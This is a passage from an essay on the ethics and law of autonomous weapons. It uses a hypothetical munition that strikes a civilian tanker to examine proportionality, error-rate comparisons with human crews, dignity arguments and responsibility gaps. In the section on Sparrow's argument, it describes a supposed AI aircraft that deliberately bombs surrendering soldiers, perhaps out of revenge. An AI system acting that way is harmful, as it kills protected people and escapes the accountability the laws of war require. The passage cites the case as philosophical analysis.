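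Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, takes the opposite view of timing. In *Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity, she argues that the rules require value judgements about the circumstances of a particular attack, so human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. A 2023 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) left open the question of how far IHL permits people to rely on autonomous functions for such judgements.

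Whether anyone decided to attack the tanker depends on what counts as an attack. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and sets no limit on their size. The commander made the decision if the whole three-hour search was one attack, but nobody did if each dive was a separate attack. The wider reading fits the way armies treat an artillery barrage, but it has limits. Attackers must direct each attack at a specific military objective, and Article 51 forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate objectives in a town or village as one. The ICRC wants limits on area, duration and number of strikes partly so that people can judge a specific attack. A reasonable test would be whether what the commander knew at launch is still likely to be true at the last strike, which is doubtful after three hours on a road with fifty trucks.

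The duty to cancel an attack is the better textual argument for continuing judgement. An attacker must call off an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military. If the launch crew has no image of the target, nothing can become apparent to them. On a literal reading, an army could comply by making sure that nobody looks, which is hard to reconcile with a duty of constant care. Yet a commander can show care by limiting the weapon to a short search of empty ground, so the duty of care does not always require somebody to watch a screen.

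Defenders can add that commanders already decide by rule. Soldiers at a checkpoint may have orders to fire on any car that ignores a warning and crosses a line. The philosopher Joseph Raz called orders exclusionary reasons because they give soldiers a reason to act and a reason not to act on their own view of the merits. If Raz is right, Lieblich and Benvenisti expect more discretion from soldiers than armies do.

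Administrative law also allows more use of rules than their argument suggests. Lieblich cites British Oxygen v Minister of Technology, an English case in which the House of Lords upheld officials' refusal to give grants for any item that cost less than £25. Lord Reid thought officials could adopt such a rule if they remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A soldier applying a rule at the checkpoint can notice that the driver is a frightened teenager who has misread the sign. In the tanker case the force also followed a rule, but nobody was in a position to notice anything like that. The objection is therefore right only in part. An army may decide by rule, but it needs some way of finding out when a case does not fit.

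### Was the tanker incidental harm?

The commander could have expected one false match during the search. One approach is to count the expected deaths from that match as incidental harm, add them to the likely deaths of civilians near real launchers, and apply the proportionality rule to the total. The other is to treat the tanker as the object of the attack, in which case the harm was not incidental and the planners would have to show that they had done everything feasible to verify the target.

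If mistakes count in the proportionality calculation, a valuable enough target can justify them. A commander whose town is under heavy rocket fire might accept five false matches to destroy the launchers. If mistakes fall only under the duty to verify targets, planners cannot skip a feasible check because the launchers are valuable. But that duty does not limit the mistakes that remain after every feasible check, and an army with poor sensors could say that nothing more was possible.

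The ICRC distinguishes the risk that a civilian bus might trigger a weapon meant for military vehicles from the risk that a strike on a real military vehicle might harm civilians nearby. Article 57 likewise has separate rules for verifying targets and for avoiding excessive harm. But proportionality covers incidental harm that "may be expected" from an attack, and if the whole search was the attack, a false match was an expected side effect. It would be strange to make the commander weigh the lives of people standing beside a launcher but not those of people in trucks that the munitions will probably hit. The best reading applies both rules, so planners must first reduce the expected mistakes as far as is feasible and then count those that remain as civilian harm.

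Suppose a stricter match threshold would have halved the error rate while reducing the share of launchers that the classifier accepts from 90% to 80%. With two launchers in the area, the expected number of launchers hit would fall from 1.8 to 1.6. The expected number of civilian trucks hit would fall from 1 to 0.5, which would also reduce the expected harm to people in or near them. If the crew could have changed this setting, leaving it unchanged seems to fall short of doing everything feasible, even if the original search would have passed the proportionality test.

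A munition that sent back an image would have helped more, but the commander did not have one. Article 57 places the duties to verify targets and choose weapons carefully on those who plan or decide upon an attack, which probably excludes the procurement officer who bought the cheaper model. The state's weapons review does not cover that choice either, because Article 36 requires the state to determine whether a weapon would be unlawful to use, but not whether it could have bought a safer one.

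## If a machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, does the missing judgement still matter?

Human crews also attack the wrong vehicles, so a person who saw the image in the tanker case might not have recognised a water tanker. The case has so far favoured critics of autonomous weapons because it is easy to assume that a person would have. If a crew looking at all fifty trucks would have struck more of them than the munitions did, fewer civilians died than if a crew had looked. A speaker at the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) distinguished the "missing human", who has no role in the decision, from the "inadequate machine", which has too little information to be accurate. Engineers may be able to fix the second problem with a better classifier, but a human would still have no role in the decision.

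### Arkin's case for the machine

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin claims that machines, though imperfect, could comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do, which would save civilian lives. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it might report crimes by the soldiers it accompanies. Arkin also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", where people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He cites research suggesting that this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

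Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of the soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment.

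In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin suggests that if robots outperform soldiers in this respect, there may be a moral imperative to use them. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies attacking cities should use precision-guided bombs. But he expects robots to succeed only in narrow situations, and "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards.

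Arkin's first reason is persuasive when the alternative to a robot is a frightened soldier at a checkpoint, but less so when it is a drone pilot, who is in no danger either. Much of the benefit he credits to autonomy comes from removing the crew from the battlefield, which remote control also does. The fair comparison in the tanker case is therefore with a remote crew that sees the munition's images, though such a crew can still be tired, biased or in a hurry.

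Arkin's own design includes an "ethical governor", a module that holds the laws of war and the rules of engagement and is supposed to keep the robot within them. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the robot must classify a situation correctly before any rule can help. In the tanker case, a governor that contained every rule of IHL could still have allowed the attack, because the classifier would have classified the vehicle as a rocket launcher.

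### A duty to develop the weapons

The philosopher Erich Riesen defends a stronger position in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA. In 2010 another philosopher, Bradley Strawser, defended drones on the principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this principle to psychological harm and the risk of becoming morally culpable. He concludes that states have strong reasons to develop autonomous weapons and, once the technology is good enough, to use them unless other objections outweigh those reasons. On this argument, the machine only has to match, not beat, the average performance of weapons with a human in the loop.

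Riesen supports the point about culpability with a thought experiment. A drone strike on a house could kill three terrorist leaders, but it would also kill three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and commanders votes. Riesen prefers the panel even if it is no more likely to be right, because its members would share the guilt if they were wrong. He thinks guilt is like pain, in that it is better for a hundred people to suffer one unit each than for one person to suffer a hundred.

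The example doesn't quite support the case for the weapon, because all eleven people on the panel share a judgement about that particular house, while nobody made a judgement about the tanker. Riesen replies to a related worry by saying that spreading responsibility cannot make a machine behave worse. That is true of the munition, but spreading responsibility can make the people who set its threshold less careful, since each expects to carry only a little of the guilt.

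### Who has counted the mistakes?

None of this shows how often crews and machines hit the wrong target under the same conditions. The Army survey asked about attitudes and mistreatment, but a soldier who would never mistreat a prisoner may still mistake a tanker for a launcher. The research on misidentification in Afghanistan gives only its share of civilian casualties. It doesn't count the vehicles that crews examined and correctly left alone, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. On the machine side, Arkin's laboratory tested a prototype in simulation. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) calls claims of lower risk to civilians contentious "in the absence of supporting evidence".

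A proper comparison would show crews and classifiers the same vehicles, in the same light and with the same time to decide, and would record correct refusals as well as strikes. If crews really attack 4 in 100 civilian trucks and the machine attacks 2 in 100, each would need to be shown about 1,140 civilian trucks for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that errors are independent. If the classifier fails only in a certain evening light, a test using a thousand trucks filmed on one sunny afternoon would provide almost no evidence of the danger. Armed forces may hold better data than they publish, but Arkin and Riesen do not cite any such comparison, and Riesen treats the machine's reliability as an open empirical question.

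### One more wrongful strike

Suppose an army has run the trial and the figures are right. A crew that looks at each vehicle attacks 4 in 100 civilian trucks by mistake, and the munitions attack 2 in 100. Both find launchers equally well, and neither choice puts the army's own soldiers at risk. With fifty trucks in the search area, the army should expect two mistaken strikes with the crew and one with the munitions. If each strike kills three people, as at the tanker, choosing the crew means three more expected civilian deaths.

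In an equal-outcome test, the crew and the machine both attack 2 in 100 civilian trucks, so anyone who still prefers the crew must value human judgement for something besides its accuracy. In the fewer-errors test, the crew's rate returns to 4 in 100, and the question is whether that other value justifies attacking two more civilian trucks in every 100.

Philosophers call a moral theory deontological if it sometimes forbids an act even though the act would produce the best results. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. The case for using the crew is different, because a surgeon who refuses kills nobody, whereas the army kills civilians by mistake whichever option it chooses. Justifying the crew requires showing that a machine's strike does a wrong that a person's strike does not, and that avoiding this wrong matters enough to justify hitting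 more trucks.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) defended two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. One is that decisions in war need moral judgement, which no list of rules can capture. Riesen answers that a weapon only has to carry out judgements people made beforehand, and that experiments must settle whether it can do so reliably. If he is right, this objection is mostly about results, and a machine that made the right decisions would overcome it.

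Still, it exposes a weakness in the fewer-errors test. Skerker and colleagues distinguish empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, from practical ones, such as reacting too late, and moral ones, such as knowing the facts but weighing them wrongly. The rate of 2 in 100 counts only trucks that the machine mistakes for launchers. If a munition correctly identified a launcher beside a crowded clinic and dived anyway, the rate would stay the same. An army that compared crews and machines only by this rate could therefore choose the worse of the two.

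The other objection would hold even for a machine with perfect results:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if the killer acts for the right reasons. Augustine and later writers on just war asked about a soldier's intentions as well as his deeds.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and these probably require consciousness.
3. Present machines have no such states, and those of the near future are unlikely to have them.
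4. So an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, however accurate it is.

Purves and Jenkins later acknowledged, writing with Skerker, that the argument "cuts both ways". A machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act out of hatred either, and if most soldiers killed from evil motives, the argument would favour replacing them. A conscript who fires only because he fears his sergeant also fails the first premise. Few people would conclude that an army must prefer a soldier who makes more mistakes but has better motives.

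A landmine has no reasons either, but when one kills someone, we ask about the reasons of whoever laid it. The commander in the tanker case wanted to stop rockets from landing on a town, which is a good reason. The argument therefore also has to assume that the munition, not the commander, does the killing. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, and he says the strongest form of his argument also depends on "understanding the robot itself as doing the killing". If the robot is only a means by which people kill, he thinks what respect requires is essentially a matter of convention.

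Conventions can matter a great deal, as those for treating the dead do, and there is some evidence of one about autonomous weapons. The ICRC cites a 2017 poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries in which 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them. In an earlier survey, 60% said they would rather be attacked by a remote-controlled weapon than by an autonomous one. A Dutch study came closer to the equal-outcome test by comparing autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that produced the same consequences. Concern about human dignity was still one of the main objections. But as the ICRC reports these surveys, respondents were not asked whether they would accept more civilian deaths to keep a person in charge.

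### Human agency and dignity

The ICRC's argument better explains what is missing in the tanker case because it concerns the link between a person's intention and a particular attack. The ICRC holds that people must make decisions to kill. A user who sets only a target profile, an area and a duration has no specific intention behind each attack. The target's match with the profile explains what caused the weapon to strike, but there may be no reason why anyone attacked these people in these circumstances. In the ICRC's view, how people are killed matters as well as whether they are, so such a death undermines their dignity even if they were lawful targets.

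The argument passes the equal-outcome test. It also gives sensible results for older weapons, since it counts against landmines but not against a cruise missile that somebody has aimed at a specific target. Even a conscript who obeys without thinking intends the attack he carries out and could have decided otherwise.

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) doubts that dignity can justify objecting to autonomous weapons. When an artillery operator fires a mortar shell at enemy positions, nobody decides which soldier there will die. Soldiers often die because they were in the wrong place, and he sees no difference when a machine picks one of them. He also does not think that the killer must appreciate the value of life, since NATO pilots bombing from 15,000 feet over Kosovo probably did not have it foremost in mind.

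The ICRC can reply that the mortar crew at least decided to fire at that position at that moment. This preserves the distinction but makes dignity depend on much less than individual consideration. The soldier under the shell received no more personal attention than the soldier under the munition, although somebody did decide to attack the place where he was. That decision may be worth preserving when doing so causes no extra harm, but it is a weak reason for killing three more civilians.

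The civilians' own dignity doesn't give much reason to prefer soldiers either. If a crew mistakes the tanker for a launcher, it is hard to see why the driver should prefer being killed by their mistake to being killed by a machine's, although his family might later get an explanation from the crew. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* also raises the possibility that dignity could favour weapons that kill quickly and precisely, because imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly without medical care.

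The ICRC says that claims about fewer civilian deaths depend on the context, while concerns about dignity are universal. But a universal concern can still be outweighed in every context. In its report, the ICRC says only that its ethical concerns could have consequences "perhaps precluding" autonomous weapons designed to attack people and, depending on the danger to human life, could limit those that attack objects.

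### What combatants owe one another

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins try to identify a wrong that would remain even if the machine never misidentified anyone. They begin with the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may kill each other, whichever side is right about the war. On their account, volunteer soldiers can be understood to give up their right not to be targeted in return for the same concession from the enemy. Soldiers give up this right only to enemies who follow the rules of war.

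People can cede a right like this only to somebody who can bear duties, which requires recognising moral reasons and understanding the value of a life. Skerker and colleagues think a machine can't do this because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its mortality. The commander who holds the permission can't pass it on to the machine, just as an accountant who is allowed to see a client's papers can't send them to another firm. A soldier killed by such a machine has therefore been wronged, even if he was a lawful target.

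A missile officer on a submarine satisfies these conditions because he makes the targeting decision and can grapple with its weight, although he never sees the people he kills. A thoughtless conscript also satisfies them, since the theory requires only the capacity to act for moral reasons, not its use. An army of trained dogs or of children would not. The theory is less complete when conscripts are the victims, because Skerker and colleagues set aside the more complicated argument for why people who never volunteered must accept the arrangement.

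Their argument has difficulty with simple weapons. A critic might say that a machine too crude to follow the laws of war is just a tool, so the commander who uses it does the killing. They concede this and restrict their reply to future machines that could obey the rules at least as well as soldiers. The munition in the tanker case compares images with a profile and cannot recognise surrender, so their argument seems to permit it, along with the landmine. If engineers improved it until it spared surrendering soldiers, it might become something to which nobody could cede a right. They could reply that crude weapons are wrong for other reasons, such as failing to distinguish soldiers from civilians. It would still be strange if sparing more people made the weapon's remaining attacks wrongful.

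The theory also doesn't clearly explain why the truck drivers would object to the machine. Skerker and colleagues say that civilians accept some risk from foreign armies, but only from agents who understand the value of life. Yet they justify the rule of proportionality by asking what all civilians could accept, given that everyone wants protection and nobody wants to be killed in an attack. By that method, the truck drivers would presumably choose the machine, because it halves their risk. Skerker and colleagues decline to say whether their objection outweighs the lives that autonomous weapons might save.

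### The freedom not to kill

Leveringhaus makes the most modest of the four arguments, that people should keep the chance to reconsider a decision to kill. As a lawful target, an enemy soldier has no right to be spared out of pity or mercy, but Leveringhaus thinks something valuable is lost when nobody can refuse to kill him.

Arkin cites evidence that such restraint may be common. In US Army interviews from the Second World War, only 15% of the men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have disputed the figure, which came from S. L. A. Marshall. Arkin takes such evidence to suggest that soldiers lacked an "offensive spirit". If reluctance to kill explains even part of it, a machine without that reluctance will kill enemy soldiers whom people would have spared. These deaths are lawful, so they don't count as errors, but anyone who defends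 the weapons on humanitarian grounds should include them.

Leveringhaus holds that nobody has a right to mercy, so he accepts that saving enough lives could justify giving it up. He does not say how many lives would be enough, but he puts the burden of proof on the weapons' defenders and doubts that current machines perform any better than people.

### What does each argument forbid?

The table sets the four arguments against the same cases. The missile is one that somebody has aimed at a chosen target.

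| Argument | Landmine | Long-range missile | Unthinking conscript | Machine that errs far less | Force of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right reasons (Purves and colleagues) | Objectionable only if the mine itself counts as the killer | Acceptable | Objectionable | Still objectionable | Forbids the weapon outright, if the machine counts as the killer |
| Agency and dignity (ICRC) | Objectionable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Still objectionable | May forbid weapons that target people, and limits those that target objects |
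| Equality of combatants (Skerker and colleagues) | Apparently acceptable, as a mere tool | Acceptable | Acceptable | Objectionable if it can follow the laws of war | Makes each attack a wrong to its target, but leaves open whether saving lives could outweigh it |
| Freedom not to kill (Leveringhaus) | Objectionable | Largely acceptable | Acceptable, since he could refuse | Less objectionable as it saves more lives | Sets a price in lives |

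Only the argument from right reasons is meant to hold regardless of error rates, and it depends on treating the machine as the killer, which is doubtful for a munition that matches images to a profile. The other three arguments give an army good grounds to prefer the crew in the equal-outcome test. In the fewer-errors test, they don't justify the additional strike on a truck, because the human judgement they describe mainly benefits enemy soldiers, while the strike harms the truck drivers.

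The harm from insisting on crews also depends on where and how often the army attacks. If it conducts a hundred such searches a week, using crews means a hundred more expected wrongful strikes a week, or 190 more if the machine errs on only 2 in 1,000 trucks. But an army may search more often because munitions are cheap. If it carries out three searches with munitions where it would have carried out one with a crew, the expected number of wrongful strikes rises from two to three, despite the machine's lower error rate.

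In a desert with no civilians, the machine's advantage with trucks saves nobody, so we lose little by keeping human judgement there. If its targets there are enemy soldiers rather than empty radars or incoming missiles, the arguments about dignity and mercy apply fully. The case for a ban regardless of error rates is therefore strongest for weapons that target people, unless the machine is also much better than soldiers at recognising those who are wounded or trying to surrender.

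An army may also be able to use both the classifier and the crew, attacking only when both take a vehicle for a launcher. If their mistakes were independent, both would mistake 8 in 10,000 civilian trucks for launchers, or an average of 0.04 trucks in a search area with fifty. The army would miss more launchers, and jamming or lack of time would sometimes make using both impossible. The calculation also assumes that the crew would judge the image just as carefully after the machine had labelled the vehicle a launcher.

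## Is anyone morally to blame when the machine picks the wrong target?

In the tanker case, the commander and staff are to blame because they never checked whether the area met the legal reviewer's limit on civilian vehicles. Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps mostly discuss a harder case, where everyone takes proper care and the machine still kills the wrong people.

Suppose instead that the staff had checked the limit and the commander had chosen an area with only two civilian trucks in it. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of at least one false match falls from 64% to about 4%. If destroying the launchers justifies that risk, everyone else has also done their work well, and a munition still hits the tanker, it is much less clear whom to blame.

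### Machines that learn on the job

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who has control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

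Matthias's main example is a vehicle on Mars. A technician steers it from Earth by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for this, and society bears the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each crossing was and uses these records to choose its route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, it was following a route that the operator didn't choose. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the decision depended on what the vehicle learned on Mars.

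Matthias thinks programmers lose control gradually as their methods change. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct the errors. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people have to test it and watch what it does. In reinforcement learning, a machine keeps learning by trial and error while it is in use, which makes some mistakes unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody has enough control over some of their actions to be fairly held responsible.

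Matthias's argument applies only in part to the munitions in the tanker case. They don't learn after launch, so the army could test the exact software it used. The testers could measure how often the classifier was wrong, but they couldn't look inside it to find out which lighting conditions would make it fail. The argument would be stronger for a weapon that updated itself during a campaign, because its software would have changed since it was tested.

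Matthias argues in a footnote that statistics can't solve the problem. Even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best, he writes, errors are still possible, and the figure doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But we blame a drunk driver for driving even though he can't predict which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. The original commander could likewise have expected a false match without knowing which truck it would be. In the careful version, the statistics show that the risk was small, so they don't help to find a culprit.

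Matthias argued in *Things happen every day for which no one is held responsible* (The Irish Times, 2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. But if such companies deserve blame and never have to answer for what they do, the gap is one of accountability.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft with sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not mistaken them for anything else. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it may want revenge for other robots. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow argues as follows:

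1. A war is just only if it is possible to hold somebody responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon decides to do.
3. The commander who sent it is not responsible either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. He thinks we treat enemy soldiers like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them. He adds that the soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that rules such as distinction can only work if there is somebody to apply them to.

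Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

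The commander is a better candidate for blame. Sparrow accepts that if "autonomous" just means "somewhat unpredictable", using the weapon is like firing artillery, and the officer who orders the fire is responsible if a shell goes astray. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. In his view, the more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander.

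An army could dock the machine's wages, lock it up or destroy it. Sparrow doesn't count any of this as punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that would make us feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

A commanding officer's superiors could declare the officer responsible for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow replies that officers would then sometimes face punishment for things they couldn't control. He concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

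By Sparrow's own account, this argument doesn't yet apply to weapons like the munition in the tanker case, which only compares an image with a profile. He says existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. But he also thinks anti-personnel mines violate the first premise, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. The munition is more like a mine than an aircraft with a desire for revenge, so this brief remark about mines may be a better objection to the munition than his main argument.

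### Is the weapon only a tool?

In *The Soldier's Share*, Kevin Schieman agrees with Sparrow that machines can't deserve blame, but draws the opposite conclusion. He distinguishes between governing oneself and having permission to carry out a task. An autonomous weapon only has permission, so responsibility stays with the people who gave that permission. His example is the US Navy's Captor, an undersea mine from the late 1970s that launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine. The Navy claimed that Captor could tell Soviet submarines from other vessels by their sound. Like every such system, it had an error rate, and Schieman holds commanders responsible for where and when they used the mine.

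*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that Sparrow's idea of the weapon is incoherent, because if the machine's decisions are genuine enough to relieve the commander of responsibility, the machine should be responsible for them itself. Sparrow answers that child soldiers already make real decisions without being responsible in this way. Their commanders don't fully control them as a result, but the children don't understand the moral significance of their actions well enough to deserve punishment.

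The example shows that Sparrow's position is coherent, but it may not help him. If an adult gave a ten-year-old a rifle and sent him into a village, most people would blame the adult for the deaths as well as for recruiting the child, even if the adult had no idea which house the child would attack. If lack of control doesn't excuse this adult, it is hard to see why it should excuse a commander who launches a dangerous machine.

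### Can we blame a commander for taking a risk?

Schieman argues for blaming commanders by analogy with a crime by a human soldier. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman blames Green for the murders, but also blames his superiors for keeping him on duty, and thinks they would have been negligent even if he had killed nobody. A commander who should know that a weapon can't tell civilians from combatants is in a similar position to Green's superiors.

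This is a good reason to blame the original commander in the tanker case, who ignored a limit on where the munition could be used, but there was no such warning in the careful version. Schieman admits that blaming commanders may sometimes be unfair and replies "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. But this concedes Sparrow's point, since he asked whether anyone can *fairly* be blamed. An army may have good reasons to make commanders answer for everything their weapons do, and this would close an accountability gap, but it would not make a careful commander guilty.

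Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks for the answer in the chain of command, which distributes responsibility among people of different ranks. This helps when several people have each done something wrong, but not when nobody has.

If we blame people for taking risks, we also have to accept the awkward conclusion that two people who take the same risk deserve the same blame, even if only one of them causes harm. Suppose two commanders order the original search in two similar areas. One search kills three people in a tanker. The other, which had a 36% chance of causing no false matches, hits no civilian trucks. On this view both commanders are equally to blame, although probably only the first will be investigated. The tanker driver's family may find this unsatisfying, because they want to know who is to blame for his death and the answer is about how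 someone planned a search.

### Blameless accidents and acceptable failure rates

In his first premise, Sparrow accepts that nobody may be responsible for some accidental deaths in war, and objects only to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. His test therefore depends on what share of an army's wrongful strikes are somebody's fault. But this test would favour careless armies, because when an army skips its checks, it is easy to find someone to blame for most of its mistakes. An army that takes every precaution will make fewer mistakes, but nobody will be to blame for most of them.

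Sparrow can avoid this result because he asks for somebody who is responsible for the decision to kill, and that person need not be blameworthy. A pilot who reasonably mistakes a tanker for a launcher has a good excuse, but he still made that decision. On this reading, the problem in the careful version is that nobody decided to attack this particular vehicle. That makes the first premise more plausible, but also very similar to the arguments about human agency and dignity, which don't easily explain why a missing decision should matter more than additional deaths.

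The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller instead tie responsibility to a tolerable failure rate that people set in advance. Engineers already think about bridges this way. No bridge is perfectly safe, so somebody has to decide how much risk of collapse is acceptable. Suppose a regulator allows the munition to attack 2 in 100 civilian trucks by mistake. If it attacks more than that because the engineers did poor work, they are to blame. If it attacks more because the commander used it in conditions it wasn't built for, the commander is to blame. The regulator is to blame if the limit was too lenient. If everyone stays within a reasonable limit, nobody is to blame for a particular mistake, just as a well-built bridge can collapse in an exceptional flood without anyone being to blame.

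This gives a clear answer in the careful version, but applying it takes a lot of data. If the munitions hit three out of fifty civilian trucks, the observed failure rate is 6%, but a munition with a true rate of 2% would hit three or more out of fifty about 8% of the time. Investigators would need records from many searches to tell whether the engineers had missed the standard or the army had just been unlucky.

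The comparison with bridges also has a moral weakness. People who drive across a bridge benefit from it and can vote for the government that regulates it. The truck drivers live on the enemy's side of the front line and had no say in the figure of 2 in 100. A state could still set a limit that they would have reason to accept, for instance because every other way of stopping the rockets would be more dangerous for them. But approval by the state's own regulator doesn't show that the limit is fair to them.

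### A true gap, an untraceable fault or bad luck?

It is easy to confuse cases where nobody is to blame with cases where nobody can find out who is. Suppose the classifier failed because a contractor knowingly used bad labels, then deleted the records. The contractor is to blame for the deaths, but investigators can't identify who it was. Better record-keeping would solve this problem, so the case gives no reason to think that machines make blame impossible.

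To tell bad luck from a true responsibility gap, we can ask whether we would blame a soldier who made the same mistake. Suppose the image was blurred and the tanker looked so much like a launcher that a careful soldier would have attacked it too. We wouldn't blame the soldier, so we shouldn't be surprised that nobody is to blame when a machine does the same. This still technically meets the definition of a responsibility gap, but using a machine hasn't changed who deserves blame.

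Now suppose the image was sharp and any competent soldier would have seen that the vehicle was a tanker. A soldier who attacked it would have been reckless. A machine can't be reckless, and the people who built, tested and launched it weren't reckless either if they took proper care. This is a true responsibility gap, because replacing the soldier with a machine has removed the person we would have blamed. It can happen with simple software, since classifiers sometimes fail on images that people find easy.

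But such a gap should not last long. Once the engineers know that the classifier confuses tankers with launchers in sharp images, anyone who uses it again without correcting the error or avoiding tankers is knowingly taking that risk. Somebody would be to blame for a second strike of the same kind, provided the army investigated the first.

### Four gaps in one strike

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people mean several things by a responsibility gap and that each needs its own remedy. They distinguish four gaps, which the table applies to the original tanker case.

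| Gap | What is missing | Does it arise in the tanker case? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for the harm | No. The commander and staff ignored the limit on civilian vehicles |
| Moral accountability | People who understand and can explain their part in what happened | Yes. The commander can explain the search, but nobody can explain why the classifier accepted this tanker |
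| Public accountability | Officials who must explain the decision to the public | Perhaps. It depends on whether the army keeps its records and who can demand them |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of a duty to prevent the harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Yes. Nobody thought it was their job to compare the legal reviewer's limit with the traffic on the road |

The strike therefore creates at least two of the gaps even though people are to blame for it. Punishing the commander would not explain the classifier's mistake or give anyone the job of checking the next road. In the careful version, everybody knew their duties and carried them out, so there may be a culpability gap but no gap in active responsibility.

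### Is somebody always responsible?

Some recent work treats whether gaps exist as a mathematical question. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call an agent responsible for a bad outcome if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did later. They imagine two factories beside a river, each with 20 kg of a pollutant, when 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A dumps its pollutant first, then factory B does the same. Factory A couldn't have guaranteed that the fish would survive, because B might have polluted the river anyway. Factory B couldn't have saved them either, because A had already dumped enough to kill them. Under this definition, neither factory is responsible for the dead fish.

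However, if A had not polluted the river, B alone could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. Jiang and Naumov therefore hold A responsible for the gap itself and call this second-order responsibility. With more factories, there may be a gap at this level too, and at higher levels. They prove that when a fixed number of agents each act once, in order, and know what the earlier ones did, somebody is always responsible at some level.

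On their definition, there isn't even a first-level gap in the tanker case. The commander could have guaranteed the tanker's safety by cancelling the search, and the crew by refusing to launch. But this is also true in the careful version, where launching was reasonable and the rockets would otherwise have kept landing on a town. The theorem identifies somebody who could have prevented the harm, but doesn't show that they should have. It may also identify the wrong kind of agent. If we count the munition as the last agent in the sequence, it is responsible too, because it could have held its fire.

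Jiang and Naumov also discuss a problem with group decisions. Suppose three officers vote separately on whether the intelligence is recent, the area is suitable and the classifier is reliable. Each officer doubts a different condition, so each would oppose the launch. But every condition passes by two votes to one, and the launch goes ahead. They cite a proof by Braham and van Hees that such a procedure can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one person decides. This gives some support to the military habit of leaving the final decision to a single commander, although a commander who approves a search still doesn't decide on each target.

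### A claimed proof of impossibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that some groups of people and AI systems cannot assign responsibility properly. Their preprint sets four requirements:

1. Only those who helped to cause an outcome can have a share of the responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
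3. At least one share must be more than trivial.
4. The shares must add up to 1.

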